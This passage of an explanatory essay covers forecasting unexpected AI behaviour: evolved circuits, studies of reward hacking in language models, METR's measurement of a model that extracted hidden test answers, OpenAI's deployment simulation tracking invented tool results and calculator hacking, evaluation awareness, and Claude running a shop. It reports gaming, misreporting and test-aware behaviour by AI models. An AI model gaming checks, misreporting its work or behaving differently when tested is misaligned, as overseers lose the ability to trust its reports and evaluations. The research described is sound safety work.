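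Moving the cars to a new place has a similar effect. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those they trained or tested it in. Cars that had learned to deal with closures in Phoenix would not necessarily cope with them in the Bay Area, where in May the trouble came from gaps between cones rather than signs on ramps. A crash rate from one city is still a sensible starting point for forecasting the rate in another, especially if the two cities have similar weather, roads and driving habits. The forecast becomes more reliable as the cars drive more miles in the new city, but by then they are already carrying passengers.

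Adding freeways was a shift of this kind within cities that Waymo already served. The comparison with human drivers by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove through January 2025, before the company offered freeway rides to the public. The best evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers therefore came from roads other than the freeways from which California later banned them.

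## Evolved and trained programs: goals met in ways nobody foresaw

Driverless taxis surprised their makers when they met situations on the road that nobody had anticipated. A design program can also surprise its makers in the laboratory, by producing an option they hadn't considered. Yudkowsky had this second kind of surprise in mind when he wrote that an AI less competent than people might still be cognitively uncontainable. The clearest examples come from programs that don't understand what they are designing.

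### Variation, scoring and selection

An evolutionary algorithm designs things by trial and error. It starts with a batch of random designs and then repeats three steps:

1. It scores each design, using a formula that a researcher wrote beforehand.
2. It picks parents for the next batch, favouring designs with high scores.
3. It copies the parents with small random changes, often combining parts of two.

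The algorithm uses only the scores. If a researcher scores robots by how far they travel, a robot that rolls ten metres beats one that walks nine, even if she wanted a walker.

### Thompson's circuit

In the best-known case, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip, as described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The chip was a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and software could set what each cell did and how it connected to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner with one input and one output. A string of 1,800 bits specified each design.

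The circuit had to tell apart two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second, by settling its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock or a few timing components would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes 20,000 times as long to complete one cycle. Thompson reports that many people thought the task impossible.

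To test a design, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially

|average output voltage during the low tone − average output voltage during the high tone|.

Thompson adjusted the formula slightly so that circuits passing their input straight to their output scored zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on them.

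Each batch held 50 designs. The best design went into the next batch unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring with two or three random changes each. Over 5,000 batches, this comes to about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or roughly two weeks. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible designs, a number with 542 digits, so the search tried only a tiny fraction of them.

The best design in the first batch produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By batch 3,500, the best design told the tones apart almost perfectly, and the last stray spikes in the output disappeared around batch 4,100.

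To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that froze cells at a constant output one after another and kept each one frozen if the circuit still worked just as well. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, but freezing them still made the circuit worse, and one was essential even though its own output wasn't used. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

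In Thompson's measurements, the circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the chip had experienced during the search. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small part of the time. Later accounts make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on the quirks of one particular chip.

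He also loaded the final batch onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best design lost about 7 per cent of its score there, but another design in the batch scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more batches, full performance was restored. The original circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same type. So the circuit depended on its exact surroundings, but it still worked, though less well, after moderate changes to them.

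### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. Layzell gave the evolutionary search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but not the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. His first attempts rewarded only oscillation and failed, because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise, so that the search had early results to improve on.

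Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough for the two-thousandths of a second that the test lasted. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Other circuits in the same laboratory depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in to measure them, because the oscilloscope gave the current a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench.

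*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports a similar problem in a separate experiment. The evolved circuits met their frequency goal by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency, which the measurement registered as the target.

### Why engineers had not considered these designs

Thompson explains that an engineer who wanted to use everything a chip can physically do would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Nobody can design a circuit that way, so engineers divide it into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and treat each part as a simple unit. For example, they treat a logic gate as either on or off, although it is a group of transistors whose voltage can take any value in between.

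This simplification holds only if engineers follow certain rules, such as using a clock to control feedback loops. The search had no such rules and tested each design on the physical chip, so any effect that raised the score could survive, including those the simplification leaves out.

The radio could not have appeared if Layzell had tested his designs in a simulation. Bird and Layzell note that whoever writes a simulation must decide in advance what can influence a circuit, and nobody would think to include the computers across the room. They later simulated the oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated versions failed to oscillate. A forecaster with a complete wiring diagram would also have predicted that the working circuits would fail, because the diagram, like the worm's, left out effects that mattered.

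### Specification gaming

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted by unexpected means, but the radio got a high score without doing what Layzell wanted. The radio is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the literal goal or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. Researchers also call it reward hacking, especially when it happens during training.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms for stories of surprising results, and published 32 of them. The table lists three, and the last two involve GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software.

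| Intended result | Score as written | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep moving |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output are in order | A program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order |
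| A program whose output matches a correct answer stored in a file | How little the output differs from the file | A program that deleted the file, after which the test gave every program full marks |

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. He expected copying speeds to stay level.

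They did at first, but then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the surviving organisms stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. He switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then often copy faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

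### How often language models game their tasks

Companies train language models with a related loop called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. But a language model can also read its instructions, and sometimes the code that will check its work, so it can game a score that wasn't used in its training.

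Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks that each offered a way to score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks, but one task file was empty, and a simple program checked only that every answer existed and had the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another, a model could meet its sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

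Every frontier model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In four pairs of openly available models, compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the gaming rate rose by between 32 and 170 per cent. A 170 per cent rise would take a rate from 10 to 27 per cent. The increase was much larger in coding tasks, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

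Other tests give different rates. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rate of zero is encouraging, but by the rule of three it only puts an upper limit on the true rate, and it provides little evidence about tasks unlike those in the benchmark.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of this kind, one of them on models that learned to tamper with their own rewards. It finds that they provide only weak evidence, because the conditions were artificial and the tampering rate was below 1 per cent. Such tests are better for comparing models on the same tasks than for forecasting how often a model will game the tasks people give it at work.

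### Eleven hours or 270

Gaming can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 software tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

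METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

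| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model. Whether the model appears able to do long tasks at all therefore depends largely on how those attempts are scored. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work.

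OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR also says that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

### The objection that these were obvious mistakes

One could object that these results are evidence of careless scoring rather than of unpredictable agents. An empty list passes a test for sorting because it has no numbers out of order, and anyone who thought about this for a minute would have added a check for missing numbers.

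This is partly right. In the sorting example, people had all the facts they needed to foresee the empty list. It followed from a test they had written, but they had not worked out the consequence, much as Turing had not always calculated enough to know what his machines would do. Foreseeing the radio, however, required knowing that computers in the room gave off a usable signal and that the circuit board could pick it up.

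Lehman and colleagues reply that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. That is true in general, but it doesn't show that any particular mistake was hard to foresee. Repeated surprises are better evidence, because a researcher who has just fixed one loophole has reason to look for others.

Peter Krcah, for example, wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and the search sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started nearest the ground rose, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. These fell head first and swung their feet into the air. Ofria's random inputs failed in a similar way.

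William Punch had the same experience when he worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point, which is physically impossible. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

A few researchers also had definite expectations beforehand. Antoine Cully's team used a search to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk with each foot on the ground for different fractions of the time. They assumed that no robot could walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The doubts about Thompson's tone task were also mistaken predictions that something could not happen.

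The collection cannot show how often such surprises occur, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the searches that did what their designers expected. The researchers also described most of their expectations after learning the results.

### Which kinds of gaming people can now predict

The general problem has become easier to foresee. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of gaming in long programming tasks, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost any score standing in for a true goal can be hacked, meaning that some change in behaviour would raise the score while making the real result worse. The proof doesn't identify the change or show that a particular search will find it.

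Researchers can also predict some types of gaming. GenProg deleted an answer file and GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer. Both cases involved the material used for marking, so gaming is foreseeable when a program can reach such material. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had to think of a way to game each of their eight tasks before they could test for it, and the models used most of those ways. They also hypothesised that reinforcement learning would raise the gaming rate, and it did in all four pairs.

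*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, an older set of simple test environments built around known types of failure, so that language models can attempt them in text. Frontier models also gamed several of these environments, without any training on them. In one environment, models appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the task, so their good score was not a good reason to trust them.

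Rates and exact methods remain harder to predict. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason usually raised its overall gaming rate slightly, but every model gamed less in at least one setting. Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. According to Lehman and colleagues, experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolutionary algorithms but still get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

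Designers can forbid an exploit they know about. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each task, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales task but fell much less in the coding tasks. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, because nobody would know every exploit to forbid.

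## Language models: forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

Before releasing a language model, a company can test it for known exploits, but those tests can't catch exploits that nobody has thought of. The company can also run the model on requests that people have already made and count what goes wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used this method to forecast its models' behavior, and how the forecasts compared with what the models did after release. OpenAI forecast only rates and didn't try to predict what a model would write to a particular person.

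### Replaying old conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations between users and the current model.
2. Cut off each conversation just after the chosen message, so that the current model's reply is gone.
3. Have the new model write a reply instead.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and have another language model grade every reply for the familiar kinds.
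5. Use the share of bad replies as the forecast. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

Users have already supplied a large sample of the situations the model will meet, so nobody has to list them. The developer also has the exact system it wants to forecast, which nobody had for the toads of 2005. But the simulation uses the previous model's conversations, so the forecast depends on the new model's conversations being similar.

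The team simulated only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns had not made the forecasts noticeably better.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released from August 2025 to March 2026. It uses about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a search.

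The sample left out business customers, OpenAI employees, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team made the others retrospectively, from old data. They first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The team later found two mistakes in the figures they had compared the forecasts with, and each correction made the method look worse.

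### How good the forecasts were

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
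| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Misstated tool results became three times as common, and the simulation's first forecast was within 5 per cent of the new rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across the forecasts of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7.

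When a rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. The team also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content and use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 large changes in those categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the existing tests for 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, which they had not detected from any model, so they gave no direction.

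These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change by 1.5 times. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests were right in 16.

Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knows which are which will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that simply reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

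A forecast that the old rates would not change was hard to beat. The team scored each forecast by how unlikely the number of cases they later counted would be if the forecast were right. The simulation did better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. That average depends heavily on a few common kinds. Without its bad forecast for one kind, statements that the model's own reasoning contradicted, the simulation would have had the better average.

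The simulation predicted better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It also did better than rates estimated from the existing tests in 6 of 9 categories. That advantage was only just statistically significant, and the team does not treat it as confirmed because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either the old rates or the estimates from existing tests.

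### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table covers what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. When the team later ran their search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so the method would have caught the problem before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour.

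The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, which in 700,000 conversations means 246 cases instead of about 12.

To find the source of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. This separates the error into two parts. Suppose the forecast from old conversations is 10 per 100,000, the simulated rate on new conversations is 12, and the real rate is 36. The real rate is then 3.6 times the forecast. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2, and differences between the simulation and the real service account for the remaining factor of 3. The two parts can also partly cancel, when one raises the rate and the other lowers it.

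Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real service, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the software they used to run the model differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this, but measuring how much it helped will require new forecasts.

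OpenAI could run the model as often as it liked, but it still misjudged calculator hacking, apparently because the simulated environment was slightly inaccurate. Studying the model more closely would not have corrected the inaccuracy.

### When the conversations change

The other part of the error comes from distribution shift, which also affects driverless cars in a new city. People may ask a new model for different things because of the season, the news, a new tool, or the model's abilities. In this study the shift added little error, probably because each release followed the last within months and served much the same users. Williams and colleagues warn that this result is not evidence about a model with very different abilities.

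For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI had adjusted the models' standing instructions during those months, which may explain some of the variation. The team concluded that sampling only the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

The team also tested a much bigger shift by having three newer models each answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more, which is somewhat better than chance. Conversations two years out of date therefore still gave a rough idea of which problems were common.

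### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a forecast of its behaviour wrong, a problem that doesn't arise with toads or taxis. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. According to a 2026 post by OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

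Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They first had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and classify it as real use or a test. The copy classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and between 98.9 and 100 per cent of ordinary tests. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

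A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. These appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of alignment tests. The team also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the model. This appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and up to 76 per cent of alignment tests. On all three measures, the figures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

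A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulations.

The last two measures count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss a model that noticed a test and didn't mention it. Models noticing that they are being tested is a growing problem for ordinary tests. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

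### Simulating the tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation, but a model working as a programmer may use tools hundreds of times in one task. It reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. These conditions are hard to recreate months later. Developers also can't test an unreleased model on the live systems, because it might delete or leak something, which is the harm they are trying to forecast.

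Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could look up what the tools had returned in the original task. It also had a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

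To see how realistic the results were, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information. With all of it, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. However, the team had refined the simulation over eight rounds against this kind of judge, and a person or a different model might notice things that GPT-5.4 missed.

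The simulated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 were close to the real ones. In most categories, the simulated rates were higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is also a forecast and needs to be checked against real use in the same way.

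### Who can check the results

OpenAI's staff studied the company's own models using its own data, and an OpenAI model graded the results. However, they registered their forecasts in advance, and they published both the forecast that was off by a factor of 21 and the corrections that weakened their case. This is good reason to trust the figures more than those in an ordinary company announcement.

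A more basic difficulty is that the same grader measured both the forecast rate and the actual rate. If it missed half of all cases, the forecast could match the result perfectly while both were half the true rate. To detect dishonesty, the grader also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Outsiders can make forecasts from WildChat, but they can't easily check them, because only OpenAI has the conversations that would show what happened. The closest outside work is by Ivanov, who designs alignment tests and reports in a forum discussion that he has made test scenarios that models cannot distinguish from real use. Such scenarios would help with evaluation awareness, but they would not test OpenAI's forecasts.

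### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation can only count failures that occur in it. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation in 10 million, and the developer simulates a million. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Suppose a model fails in a particular way once in every 10 million conversations. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. But if people held a billion conversations a day with the model after its release, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. OpenAI says its forecasting method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

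The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The team found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and concluded that any they had missed was probably no more common than about 3 in 100,000. To reach that figure, they had to assume that their search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times.

### Extrapolating from near misses

One way round the limit is to measure how close a model comes to failing. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, and Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that running each prompt only once hides this variation. If a model would comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 runs, a single run would almost certainly record a refusal, just as it would for a request the model always refuses.

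In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of producing the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a batch of prompts grows in a regular way as the batch gets bigger, so they can measure the growth in a small batch and extrapolate to a large one.

The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years from a much shorter record. For a wide range of random quantities, the largest value in a big sample follows one of only three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type known as the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

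ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If the Gumbel assumption holds, then among the highest scores the logarithm of S, the share of prompts that score above ψ, follows a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the one for which S = 1/n. Since ln(1/n) = −ln n, this gives

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Here a is negative, so the score rises steadily with ln n. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two-thirds, so −ln p falls from 9 to 6 to 4 and so on.

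| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | extrapolated |
| 100,000 | about 0.2 per cent | extrapolated |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.7 per cent | extrapolated |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would see nothing wrong, but the trend suggests that among a million prompts, one will work about once in 60 tries.

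Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models. They generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's word-by-word probabilities, to avoid running every prompt thousands of times. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

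The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Some misses were very large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

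The team also wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding being shut down or copying the model's files elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that gave the model its role, such as sales assistant. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, and the method's advantage shrank, when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

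The extrapolation rests on several assumptions. The scores have to follow the Gumbel pattern, which the team supports with an analogy and its results but does not prove. The test has to be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight, and with only ten scores, chance can shift the line noticeably. The later prompts have to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Nobody has checked the method at full scale, and the largest forecasts covered batches at most 1,000 times the size of the test.

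### Measuring small probabilities with an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the chance of any harmful reply rather than of one specific sentence, a step that Jones and colleagues mostly avoided. They first show that checking only one reply per request can miss much of the risk. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

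Answering every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful replies, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original. The original's chance of a harmful reply is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 tries, the original would probably produce no harmful replies, while the unsafe version would produce about 250. In practice the ratio differs from reply to reply, so the method weights each reply separately.

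The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but took 10 to 20 times fewer replies to produce. However, the method needs access to the model's internals, and the team tried it only on fairly small open models that don't reason before answering.

The team also had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the probability of a harmful reply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A modest change in how people word their requests could therefore make a forecast of rare failures badly wrong.

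Angell and colleagues did find that forecasts work across many wordings at once. They used 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

Williams and colleagues suggest, as a next step, combining these ideas with deployment simulation by deliberately sampling the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the biased sample. They point out that this would still miss failures that depend on a new ability if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use it.

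## A shop run by a language model: long tasks among real people

OpenAI's forecasts covered single replies, each graded on its own. An agent that runs a business works for weeks, and its earlier decisions affect its later ones. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

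According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. The developers told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and selling them. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email suppliers, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesalers, without telling Claudius. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes, for example on its cash flow.

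Anthropic considered the business fairly straightforward, but its report includes no profit forecast from before the run. Anthropic made its clearest predictions afterwards, when it listed the changes it thought would fix the shop's problems.

### The first month

Claudius did some of the work competently. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

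It was much worse at setting prices. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept the price when a customer pointed this out. For a time it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

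Customers found that they could talk Claudius into discounts, and sometimes into giving things away. One employee asked why it offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic staff, who made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A discount that nearly everyone gets can turn a profit into a loss. If a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, a 25 per cent discount cuts the price to $2.25, and the shop loses 15 cents on each one.

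An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others made similar requests, and Claudius began selling "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's net value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

### An agent that claimed to be a person

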